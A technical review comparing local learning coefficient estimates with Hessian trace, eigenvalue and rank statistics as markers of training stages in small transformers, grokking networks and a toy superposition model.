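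The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate. Suppose a network has a simple solution with loss 0.10 and λ = 20, and a more accurate one with loss 0.09 and λ = 40.

| Samples n | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 670 | 791 |
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,268 |
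| 19,800 | 2,178 | 2,178 |
| 30,000 | 3,206 | 3,112 |

The two solutions change places where

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss) = 20 / 0.01 = 2,000,

which gives n ≈ 19,800. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive the same condition for reinforcement learning. There, *regret*, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible, takes the place of the loss.

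The switch is sudden because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. The odds are about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 18,800 samples, and about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the accurate one at 20,800. The smaller terms can move the switch. If the prior added 10 to the free energy of the accurate solution, the switch would come about 1,100 samples later. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can also remove a switch.

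In this example, a plot of λ against n would be flat at 20, jump to 40 near n = 19,800 and stay there. With more solutions, the plot would be a staircase.

The curves of real transformers look different, with long rises and falls and only short plateaus between them. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in the theory, and interpret each plateau as a moment when the network is close to a stable solution. They call the period of change between two plateaus a "stage". Elliott and colleagues call the plateau itself a "phase", so boundaries from the two papers are not directly comparable.

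### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference and applies to gradient descent only by analogy. A posterior covers all parameter settings and can move its weight between distant regions, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. Also, n in the formula is the number of samples, but a training curve is plotted against steps.

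According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is growing empirical evidence that gradient methods prefer degenerate solutions, although there is little reason to expect this in advance. Levine points out one theoretical link to Bayesian learning, Khan and Rue's derivation of stochastic gradient descent and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to treat training as if it were Bayesian learning, use the theory to predict stages, and then look for them in real networks.

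Elliott and colleagues ran such a test with an agent that learns to find cheese in a grid. In the case they illustrate, the cheese was fixed in the top left corner for about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was, and eventually learned to go straight to it. The team identified these phases from the agent's behaviour, not the LLC, so the test was not circular. Across 25 training runs, the LLC estimate was 28.4 ± 5.7 in the first phase and rose rapidly at the transitions to later phases, as predicted. But in every run it also drifted down during the last phase, while the agent's behaviour barely changed.

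Falling LLCs are a problem for the analogy in general. A lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions in the first place. They regard a full theory of stages in which the LLC falls as an open problem.

### The plateau rule

The rule has five steps:

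1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, with the same sampler settings throughout.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at every peak and trough.
5. If the slope comes close to zero without crossing it, mark a boundary where its absolute value is smallest, provided that value is below a chosen tolerance.

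The last step detects pauses in a continuing rise or fall. Requiring the smallest value keeps the rule from marking several neighbouring checkpoints as separate boundaries.

Suppose the slopes at nine successive checkpoints are 12, 5, 0.8, 4, 9, 3, −2, −4 and 1. The slope crosses zero between 3 and −2 and again between −4 and 1, so there are at least two boundaries. With a tolerance of 1, the pause at 0.8 is a third boundary, but with a tolerance of 0.5 it isn't, and the stages before and after it become one.

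Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, applying the rule requires no further human judgement.

The checkpoints have to be closer together than the shortest stage of interest. For the language model, the team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but mostly used every tenth one. The model's first stage lasts 900 steps, so it contains only about nine of the checkpoints they mostly used. For the regression transformer, they saved 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly and 90 spaced logarithmically to cover early training in more detail.

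Smoothing removes noise, but too much of it could merge a short stage, such as the language model's third, with its neighbours. That stage runs from step 6,500 to step 8,500, an increase of only 30 percent in the step number, while the second stage spans a sevenfold increase.

The choice between log time and ordinary time affects only pauses. The slope against log time is the step number times the ordinary slope, so both slopes are zero at the same steps. But a steady rise of 1 per 10,000 steps has a log-time slope of 0.1 at step 1,000 and 3 at step 30,000. With a tolerance of 0.5, this rise could count as a pause at step 1,000 but not at step 30,000. Hoogland and colleagues chose log time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

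### Stages in two transformers

The language model has 3.4 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. It has two layers of attention heads and nothing else between its input and output layers.

| Stage | Last step | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | +26.4 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | To use token positions and predict common short sequences |
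| LM3 | 8,500 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 50,000 | +1.77 | Final convergence |

The boundary at step 900 has the clearest support. Hoogland and colleagues set the network's position information to zero to test whether it used token positions. This barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it after that step.

The start of LM3 is less clear. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same internal channels early in LM2, before their attention patterns changed measurably. The circuit therefore began to form before the boundary at step 6,500, which marks a later, visible phase of its formation.

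The regression transformer has 51,717 parameters. Each input is a series of up to eight examples. In each example, a number y is a weighted sum of four other numbers plus noise. These weights are new in every series, so the network has to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next y.

| Stage | Last step | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | +21.4 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples |
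| LR2 | 40,000 | +149 | It learned to infer the weights from the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fell to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −44.1 | More normalization weights shrank, including in earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Normalization weights shrinking to zero could plausibly explain part of the falls in LR3 and LR4. When such a weight reaches zero, some parameters in the next layer no longer affect the output, which adds flat directions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the falls but have not shown that it does. Training included no explicit penalty on large weights, so the weights must have shrunk for some other reason.

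The learning rate may be a confounder in this run. It rose until step 250,000, which is inside stage LR4, and then fell. No stage boundary coincides with this peak, but a run with a constant learning rate would show whether the schedule shaped the late stages. The language model was trained with a constant learning rate.

### How far the evidence supports the boundaries

In both runs, the researchers found the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes in the network. The stages cover the whole run, so most things a network learns will fall within one of them. A change at a boundary, like the one at step 900, is therefore stronger evidence for the boundaries than a change within a stage.

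Some changes also happen far from any boundary. In the regression transformer, predictions late in a series stopped improving relative to those earlier in the series at around step 23,000, in the middle of LR2. Performance on unusually large inputs worsened, recovered and worsened again during LR2 and LR3, which suggests further substages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce plateaus. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are visible in the loss alone, so in this run the LLC adds only the two later boundaries.

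Repeating the training gives more confidence in the main stages. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the data. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language runs had LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split in two. The estimates are noisy late in training, so they draw no conclusions from these extra boundaries.

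The evidence for LM3 is weaker than that suggests. Wang and colleagues trained three more language models in the same way and report that some runs had no LM3, because the whole-model LLC never fell at that point. They estimated the LLC with stronger localization and fewer chains, so the disagreement could come from the sampler, the training runs, or both.

Either explanation is plausible because the LLC changes little during LM3, by −1.57, compared with +22.5 in the stage before and +8.62 in the stage after. Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of each attention head separately. In every run, the estimates for heads that memorize common token combinations began to fall after LM2. A small fall in the whole-model estimate could result from falls in some heads slightly outweighing rises in others. If so, a modest difference between runs could eliminate it.

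### Error bars, repeats and controls

The spread between sampling chains measures how much a single chain's estimate varies, so it overstates the uncertainty of the final estimate, which is an average over chains. With ten independent chains, the standard error of that average is about a third of the standard deviation across chains.

Hoogland and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.2 between sampler seeds for the regression transformer, which exceeds the entire LR5 change of +3.56. If two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 5.9. However, the checkpoints on the published curve share a seed, so some of the error may cancel in the difference. Recomputing the whole curve with several seeds would show whether it does. Applying the plateau rule to each curve would also give an error bar on the position of every boundary, and a boundary that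 appears with only some seeds is probably noise.

Repeated sampling of one training run measures sampling error, but testing whether the stages recur requires training runs with new seeds. The change in LR5, for example, is within the sampling error of a single run, but the stage appeared in all five runs.

A control run without a transition would show how often the rule finds false boundaries. Noise alone can produce peaks and troughs in a curve. If the true LLC were constant and the errors at 190 checkpoints were independent, about two thirds of the interior points would be peaks or troughs, giving about 125 false boundaries before smoothing. Smoothing would remove most of them, but how many remain depends on its strength. The control is easiest to run on small networks with known solutions, such as the toy model of superposition.

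Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer language model that serves as a partial control, since it cannot form an induction circuit but still learns other things in stages. Like the two-layer model, it began to use token positions at step 900, and its LLC curve had a plateau there. But its LLC also fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss, much as the two-layer model's did in LM3. A fall of this kind is therefore not specific to induction circuits.

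### Using the same rule for the Hessian

A fair comparison requires applying the same rule to the Hessian curve as to the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues report that the Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues reveal only one of the four boundaries in the regression run. But they defined those boundaries from the LLC curve, so that curve was certain to show all four. If they had used the Hessian trace instead, the LLC curve might not have shown every boundary.

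Both curves should use the same checkpoints, smoothing and time axis. The tolerance needs more care because the curves have different units. A slope of 1 is small for a Hessian trace in the thousands but large for an LLC estimate that changes by 1.57 over a whole stage. One solution is to divide each curve by its range over the run before applying the rule. This scaling affects which pauses the rule finds, but not the peaks and troughs.

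The approximate rank needs the same treatment, separately from the trace and the largest eigenvalues. Its curve depends on the eigenvalue threshold, just as the LLC curve depends on the localization strength, so it makes sense to run the rule at several values of each.

Both sets of boundaries then need to be compared with an independent reference, such as the steps at which the network starts to use token positions or forms induction heads. The comparison should count false boundaries as well as missed ones, because a noisy enough curve will have a peak or trough near every real transition.

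## Both measures on the same transformer training runs

Two studies have computed both Hessian statistics and LLC estimates at checkpoints of the same transformers. On the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues computed the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues but not the rank. On the two-layer language model, Wang and colleagues computed the Hessian trace, the trace of the Fisher information matrix and the approximate rank. The evidence against the rank as a stage marker therefore comes from one model, and Wang and colleagues call their result inconclusive.

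### Trace and largest eigenvalues on the regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues used the PyHessian package on a batch of 1,024 samples. The Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues sometimes moved with the LLC estimate and sometimes against it:

| Training steps | LLC estimate | Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to about 20,000 | Rises | Rise |
| About 20,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Fall |
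| 40,000 to about 120,000 | Falls | Fall |
| After about 120,000 | Keeps falling | Turn upwards |

The LLC boundaries are at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The Hessian curves turn near only one of these boundaries, the one at 126,000. Their other turn, at about step 20,000, is in the middle of a stage.

It would be easy to conclude that the LLC estimate picks up higher-order degeneracy that the Hessian cannot measure. But the two curves can part even in a perfectly quadratic basin. Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and ten others have eigenvalues of 0.1. Training then lowers the first to 50 and raises the others to 1. With the threshold of 0.2 implied by the regression sampler's settings, the statistics change as follows:

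| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 101 | 60 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 50 |
| Eigenvalues above 0.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Expected LLC estimate | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Exact Hessian rank | 11 | 11 |
| True λ | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The trace falls because one steep direction dominates it. The LLC estimate rises because each direction can add at most 1/2, however steep it is, so ten shallow directions outweigh the steep one. The approximate rank also rises. If something like this happened between steps 20,000 and 40,000, a count of eigenvalues above a low threshold would have followed the LLC estimate rather than the trace.

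There is a further reason to expect the rank to respond in this run. If the collapse of the normalization weights explains part of the LLC's fall after step 40,000, as Hoogland and colleagues conjecture, it should lower the rank too. They give a formula for a similar case, in which one matrix feeds into another. If the first matrix loses one rank and the second has 64 outputs, 64 weights stop mattering and λ falls by 32. If those weights had been ordinary curved directions, the Hessian rank would fall by 64. (In the real network the weights shrink gradually and a normalization layer sits between the matrices, so the formula is only a guide.)

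The regression run is therefore a natural test of the rank, and the model is small enough that one can compute the rank without a polynomial filter. The model has 51,717 parameters, so its full Hessian takes up about 21 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the rank on a model that develops in stages but still lets one compute the whole spectrum, and this model nearly fits that description.

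### The Hessian trace on the language model

Of the three Hessian-based measures that Wang and colleagues tried on the language model, the Hessian trace worked best. On the training data, it rose from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100,000. Its curve shows the stage boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500, where the LLC estimate starts to fall slightly. After step 17,000, the LLC estimate almost stops rising, while the trace keeps climbing.

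Wang and colleagues regard the agreement between the two measures as meaningful because they are computed so differently. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the sampler uses first derivatives at many points around it, so a numerical error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. This is a good argument that the shared boundaries are not numerical artefacts, but it is weaker evidence that the LLC estimate contains information the Hessian doesn't, because under strong localization in a quadratic basin the estimate is nearly proportional to the trace.

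They conclude that the LLC gives a clearer picture of this model's development, but note that the trace is more common in the literature and easier to tune.

### Telling attention heads apart

Both measures can also be applied to a single attention head, with the rest of the network held fixed. Wang and colleagues sorted the model's 16 heads, eight in each layer, by what they do. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. The other eleven are "multigram" heads, which mostly memorize common combinations of tokens.

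The LLC curves separate these types of head well. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the second-layer heads into two groups, with the two induction heads in one and the six multigram heads in the other. When told to form three groups in the first layer, it separated the current-token head and the pair of previous-token heads from the other heads. Wang and colleagues report that clusters fitted to this run mostly carried over to three other training runs, with a few heads misplaced.

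The Hessian traces only partly separate the types of head. In the first layer, the current-token head stands out by the size of its trace. The traces of the two previous-token heads plateau until those heads are most strongly connected to the induction heads. The multigram heads share a peak near step 6,500 or 8,500. In the second layer, the trace of one induction head peaks later than those of the other heads, but the other induction head could be mistaken for a multigram head. Its trace has two peaks, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second was a real event, the end of a plateau or noise.

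*Ablation*, which removes or replaces a head's output and records how much the loss rises, provides a check that uses neither measure. The induction head that is hard to identify from its Hessian trace is also hard to identify from its ablation curve, so the LLC does better than both on that head. At the end of training, the heads rank in a similar order by Hessian trace, by LLC estimate and by the loss increase when activations from another input replace the head's own. The LLC's advantage is mainly in the shape of the curves during training.

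The LLC also has an advantage on specialized data. On ordinary text the two induction heads end with almost the same LLC estimate, but on computer code one of them has a much higher estimate. Ablating that head does the most damage to repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head specializing in code. The Hessian traces on code were noisy, missed most of the stage boundaries and added nothing to the traces on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call this result inconclusive too, because some of their earlier runs, with less compute, had given cleaner curves.

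### The Fisher trace

The Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian that the loss would have if the model had generated the data. To estimate its trace, Wang and colleagues generated text from the model at each checkpoint and ran their Hessian trace estimator on that text. Unlike the Hessian, the Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, even away from a minimum, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel in its trace.

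The Fisher trace had much the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, and the team did not pursue it. They attribute the noise to drawing new text at every checkpoint, and suggest keeping the text fixed and reweighting it as the model changes. Their settings probably contributed too, since they used 30 samples and 5 probes for the Fisher trace, compared with 100 and 50 for the Hessian trace. Other things being equal, using a tenth as many probes makes the probe error about three times larger.

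### The approximate rank

Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian rank with the Chebyshev polynomial method, using 3 data samples, 1 probe and degree 100. They tried a fixed threshold of 500 and an adaptive one of 0.07 times the largest eigenvalue.

| | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rank over training | About 8,310 to 8,350 | About 21,700 to 22,050 |
| Total variation | About 0.5 percent | About 1.6 percent |
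| Shape of the curve | Flat early, then somewhat like the Hessian trace | No clear interpretation |

Wang and colleagues distrust the method mainly because neither curve shows the known stage boundaries and the two curves don't match. They say the problem could be the rank itself, which may miss higher-order degeneracy, their way of estimating it, or both. They did not try the rank on single heads or on other data.

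The counts also look far too high. If 8,310 eigenvalues were above 500, they would add up to more than 4 million, but the Hessian trace only reached the order of 100,000. Negative eigenvalues would have to cancel almost all of that sum. Otherwise, a trace of 100,000 allows at most 200 eigenvalues above 500. This comparison assumes that both computations used the same loss scale, which is likely because the rank estimator is the trace estimator applied to a polynomial of the Hessian.

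A likely source of the excess is the undamped polynomial's error at zero, which is about 0.017 with the fixed settings and 0.045 with the adaptive ones. Both the error and the count are about 2.6 times as large with the adaptive settings. The errors at zero do not change during training, which would explain why both curves are so flat.

The match is incomplete. With 3.4 million near-zero eigenvalues, the errors would produce counts about seven times higher than those reported. The reported counts fit roughly half a million near-zero eigenvalues, which is close to the number of weights in the model's attention layers, but Wang and colleagues describe the measurement as covering the full model. Running the estimator again with damping would settle the question.

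If most of the 8,310 is a constant error, only the fixed curve's rise of about 40 is informative. A few dozen eigenvalues above 500 would be compatible with the trace, and would explain why the curve resembles it, since both depend mainly on the steepest directions. But the curve would then count only the few dozen steepest of 3.4 million directions, so it would reveal almost nothing about how many are flat.

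### Why the rank estimate failed

Higher-order degeneracy cannot be the main reason. The Hessian trace changed visibly at steps 900 and 8,500, so some eigenvalues changed there, and a count at a suitable threshold must have changed too. If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is exactly the area under a plot of the count against the threshold. For eigenvalues 3 and 1, the count is 2 for thresholds up to 1 and then 1 for thresholds up to 3. The area is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which is the trace. A change in the trace therefore requires a change in the count at some thresholds, though not necessarily at 500. (Away from a minimum, a change in the negative eigenvalues could also move the trace, which is one more reason to count them separately.)

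Higher-order terms of the loss may still have changed at step 6,500, which the trace missed, but the LLC estimate is not good evidence that they did. With either study's settings, an isolated direction in which the loss is w⁴ adds less than 0.01 to the estimate, so the observed fall of 1.57 would require hundreds of them. The sampler could also be affected by the shape of the loss farther from the checkpoint, which the second derivatives at the checkpoint do not determine.

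Too few data samples would make the count unreliable but would not make it flat. Three contexts contain 3,069 predictions, so about three quarters of such samples would miss a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and the count describes three particular documents. But each prediction has 5,000 possible outcomes, so even three contexts allow a rank larger than the number of parameters, and the small sample does not cap the count at 8,310.

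The estimates also used very different amounts of computation. At each checkpoint, the rank estimate took 300 single-sample Hessian-vector products, not counting the power iteration for the adaptive range, and the trace took 5,000. The LLC estimate used 4 chains of 200 steps. With the batches of 100 that Hoogland and colleagues used, that comes to 80,000 single-sample gradients. Even if one Hessian-vector product counts as two gradients, the LLC estimate used more than a hundred times as much computation as the rank estimate.

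The best-supported explanation is that the threshold was too high and the polynomial was too crude to resolve a much lower threshold. The adaptive curve is no more informative, because it varied by only about 350 in total, and an average change of 0.0001 in the polynomial across 3.4 million eigenvalues could produce that.

Shirodkar's comparison of optimizers is consistent with this, since a smooth count tracked LLC estimates much better than the matrix rank did. But it compared separate networks rather than checkpoints from one run, so it does not test whether either measure marks training stages.

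### The two thresholds are not comparable yet

The LLC estimates of Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, which implies a curvature threshold of about 6.7. The rank count, with its threshold of 500, was 75 times coarser only if both computations used the same loss, which is unclear from the paper. The paper's main formula averages the loss over the tokens in a context. Its description of the Hessian computations refers only to "the loss", while its definition of the Fisher matrix uses the probability of a whole string, which corresponds to a sum over tokens.

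The choice matters because a context contains 1,023 predictions:

| | If the Hessian used the average loss | If it used the summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank threshold, per token | 500 | 0.49 |
| Largest eigenvalue, per token | About 5,000 | About 4.9 |
| Sampler's stability number (must be below 2) | 75 | 0.17 |
| Highest Hessian trace, per token | About 100,000 | About 98 |

With the average loss, the rank threshold is much coarser than the sampler's. With the summed loss, it is about 14 times finer.

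The basin is probably not quadratic over the distances the sampler travels, whichever loss the team used. If it were, the sampler's step size of 0.001 would be far too large under the first reading, and the chains would diverge. Under the second reading, the sampler would be stable, but the trace would limit the LLC estimate to about 7, whereas the published estimates for the whole model are around 100. If the basin is not quadratic, the estimate is not simply a smoothed count of Hessian eigenvalues, and 6.7 is only a rough guide to which directions it includes.

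A replication could avoid the problem by computing the Hessian and the LLC estimate from the same loss function and reporting the largest eigenvalue next to the sampler settings.

### What counts as a real boundary

Both studies judge the Hessian statistics mainly by whether they reproduce the LLC's boundaries. This assumes that those boundaries are correct, but the one at step 6,500, which some training runs lack, also depends on how the LLC is estimated. When Wang and colleagues estimated the language model's LLC on other datasets, the fall from step 6,500 to 8,500 flattened out for several of them and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 for others. They attribute this mostly to increasing the sampler setting nβ from 23 to 30, not to the data. Missing this boundary should not count against a Hessian curve, because a small change in sampler settings can move the boundary by 1,000 steps.

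Measurements of what the network does are a better reference, because they involve neither the Hessian nor the sampler. For the language model they give the following comparison:

| Step | Behaviour or attention | LLC estimate | Hessian trace | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Predictions are closest to simple word-pair statistics; the model starts to use token positions | Boundary | Boundary | None |
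| 6,500 | Two heads start attending more strongly to the previous token | Boundary in some runs | None | None |
| 8,500 | Induction heads start to form | Boundary | Boundary | None |
| 17,000 | Induction heads have formed | Boundary | Keeps rising | None |

The LLC still does best, but the trace looks better here than when judged only against the LLC. The trace detects the two changes with the clearest independent support. Its rise after step 17,000 may also reflect real learning. The loss fell by 0.34 during that last stage, almost as much as the 0.40 it fell while the induction heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the network in that stage, but Wang and colleagues later found that some first-layer heads stopped handling simple token combinations and began to support second-layer heads that handle more complex ones, such as nested brackets.

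On the regression transformer, the independent measurements change the result more:

| Step | What changed in the network | LLC estimate | Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Predictions are closest to zero | Boundary | None |
| About 4,000 | Predictions on unusually large inputs start to recover | None | None |
| About 23,000 | Later examples in a series stop adding more to accuracy than before; the recovery ends | None | Turn at about 20,000 |
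| 40,000 | Normalization weights begin to collapse | Boundary | None |
| 75,000 to 80,000 | Predictions on extreme inputs stop moving towards zero | None | None |
| About 130,000 | Predictions on extreme inputs stop moving away from zero | Boundary at 126,000 | Turn at about 120,000 |
| 320,000 | Performance on unusual inputs levels off | Boundary | None |

The Hessian curves turn at about step 20,000, close to a change in behaviour that the LLC's boundaries miss. The turn would be a false positive if the LLC were the reference. The LLC's rise does slow in the second half of the stage, when the token embeddings begin to lose a dimension, but the plateau rule does not count a slowdown as a boundary.

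This match could be a coincidence. If a turn within 15 percent of a listed step counts as a match, the ranges around the seven steps cover almost a third of the run on a logarithmic axis from step 1,000, so two turns placed at random would both match about one time in ten. The table favors the LLC in a different way, because the search for changes in the network started from the LLC's boundaries.

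A fairer test would set the list of behavioural and structural changes, and how close a match must be, before anyone computes either curve. The list should come from measurements at every checkpoint and include changes that occur within LLC stages, such as the one at step 23,000. For the regression transformer, researchers could then score the trace, the largest eigenvalues, the rank at several thresholds and the LLC estimate against the same list.

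## Both measures on small networks with known structure

Researchers understand some small networks well enough to say which structure forms during training and roughly when, so they can check a stage marker against a known mechanism. For a few of these networks they also know λ exactly, which lets them check an LLC estimate against the exact value.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers and must return the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed prime p. With p = 53, for example, 30 and 40 give 17. Networks trained on this task often *grok*, meaning that they fit the training examples early but fail on new ones until, after much more training, their accuracy on these rises abruptly.

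A network that generalizes places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Each circle belongs to a separate circuit that can do the addition, and a trained network usually has several of these circuits.

At a hackathon in October 2023, a team trained networks with GELU activations on addition modulo p and estimated the LLC of each finished network. In networks that generalized, the estimate grew linearly with p, at about twice the rate the team expected for a single circuit. To study pure memorization, the team replaced the sums with random answers. The estimate then grew with the square of the answer table's width, as does the number of entries to memorize. The quadratic fit was good up to a width of about 25 but worsened for larger tables, which the networks had trouble memorizing.

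At the largest prime, training runs produced between four and seven circuits, but their LLC estimates stayed within about 10 percent of each other. The team argued, without measuring the Hessian, that the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues would behave differently. It would be zero if one intact circuit is enough, because damaging any single circuit would then do no harm, and proportional to the number of circuits if every circuit matters.

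Two simple losses show that the argument needs such measurements. Suppose there are m ≥ 2 circuits, and let aᵢ be the vector of errors in the k weights of circuit i.

| Loss | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Product: \|a₁\|² × … × \|aₘ\|² | 0 | k/2 |
| Sum: \|a₁\|² + … + \|aₘ\|² | mk | mk/2 |

If the loss is modelled as a product over circuits, neither the Hessian rank nor λ depends on the number of circuits, m, although λ still reflects the size of one circuit; if it is modelled as a sum, both grow in proportion to m. The stable LLC estimates fit the product better, but the team noted that networks with several circuits had a much lower loss than a product would give. The real loss is probably between the two, and it is unclear how an approximate rank would behave in that case.

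### Exact values for a simpler network

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact LLCs for a network whose activation function squares its input. For modular addition, the network has 2p inputs, K hidden units and p outputs. Each hidden unit therefore has 3p weights. Doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per unit matter. If the units have no special relations to each other and are not too numerous, then

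λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Cullen and colleagues use this formula for the generalizing solution. For memorization, they consider an early period when only the outgoing weights change, and find that λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

They describe grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one, but their formulas do not show this for the network in their main experiment. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is at most 27,136 for memorization and at most 80,896 for generalization. These bounds are not directly comparable because the memorization bound assumes frozen incoming weights.

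The larger value is also impossible under the formula's assumptions, which make the Hessian rank exactly 2λ, or 161,792. At zero loss, the rank cannot exceed the number of outputs to fit, and the full addition table has 148,877 (2,809 pairs of numbers with 53 outputs each). Cullen and colleagues allow for a solution that uses fewer distinct units, and λ would fall below 27,136 if it used 343 or fewer.

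In each of these formulas, λ is half the exact Hessian rank, so they give no reason to prefer the LLC over the rank. They do predict how the LLC should scale, and the final estimates grew linearly with both p and K. Among the hackathon networks, however, larger ones had only slightly higher estimates. It is hard to say why, because the architectures and samplers differ.

### Training curves across grokking

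The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from training runs. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 copies of the network on 40 percent of the addition table. They computed the LLC estimate and the Hessian trace throughout:

| Period | Accuracy on new examples | LLC estimate | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Low | Rises to a peak | Rises to a peak |
| Grokking | Rises sharply | Falls | Falls |
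| After grokking | Steady | Keeps falling, then levels off | Rises |

Both measures mark the transition and keep changing after accuracy has settled. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, keeps simplifying the network while making the remaining active directions steeper.

Direct measurements of the weights support the idea that networks continue to simplify. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a network's first weight matrix. This is a smooth count of the matrix's singular values, which gives k when k of them are equal and the rest are zero. The effective rank rises until accuracy on new examples reaches 95 percent, then falls for the rest of training. In other modular-arithmetic experiments, this compression came at least 10,000 steps after the jump in accuracy. The late fall in the LLC estimate may therefore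 reflect a real change that does not show up in the Hessian trace. However, the effective rank and the LLC estimate do not match fully, since during the transition the effective rank is still rising while the LLC estimate is already falling.

Cullen and colleagues did not compute the Hessian rank, which is different from the effective rank of a weight matrix. An approximate Hessian rank might well have followed the LLC estimate after grokking, because a few steep directions can raise the Hessian's trace while many shallow ones flatten out.

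The hackathon team also estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints during training. A sloping loss causes error in the estimate, so they let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient. The estimates closely tracked the loss on new examples, although the team computed them from the training data alone.

However, the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is much simpler and does equally well on this task. In another grokking experiment, it followed almost the same curve as the LLC estimate, so grokking is a weak test of whether the LLC adds information beyond the weight norm. But in the late stages of the regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the weight norm rose while the LLC estimate fell.

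### The toy model of superposition

A network shows *superposition* when it stores more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) most closely studies a network with six input features, only one of which is active at a time. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and it is trained to compress the input into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature's two weights form an arrow in the plane, and training tends to arrange the arrows into regular polygons.

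One can find λ at some polygons by counting free directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which gives one free direction. In a pentagon, the network does not represent the sixth feature, so that feature's two weights and bias can change freely as long as the bias stays negative, which gives three more. These four free directions leave 18 − 4 = 14 quadratic directions.

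| Arrangement | Loss | Hessian rank | λ | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.0687 | 14 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 0.0618 | 17 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 17 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |

The exact rank and λ give the same information here. Both would jump when the network moves from the first pentagon to either of the better arrangements, and neither distinguishes those two. The LLC estimates are less exact. The estimate of 9.9 is above 9, the largest possible λ for 18 parameters, and the true value of 8.5 is just outside its error range.

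The two measures differ at squares. A square can represent four features perfectly, but the kinks of the ReLU function meet at this arrangement, so the second derivatives there depend on the direction of approach. For a network with only four features, Chen and colleagues find λ values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 on different sides, which correspond to Hessian ranks of 8 to 11. The volume law still gives a single λ of 4, because the total low-loss volume is the sum of the volumes on all sides and the smallest exponent dominates that sum. A Hessian rank computed at this point would depend on how the program handles the kinks.

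For the six-feature network, Chen and colleagues started 30 training runs near a square arrangement. In about a quarter of them, the network moved from one arrangement to another, and each time the loss dropped and the LLC estimate jumped. The weights show the arrangement directly, so this is good evidence that the LLC responds to structural change. It is weaker evidence that the LLC is useful for finding such changes, because the loss curve also shows them as clear steps.

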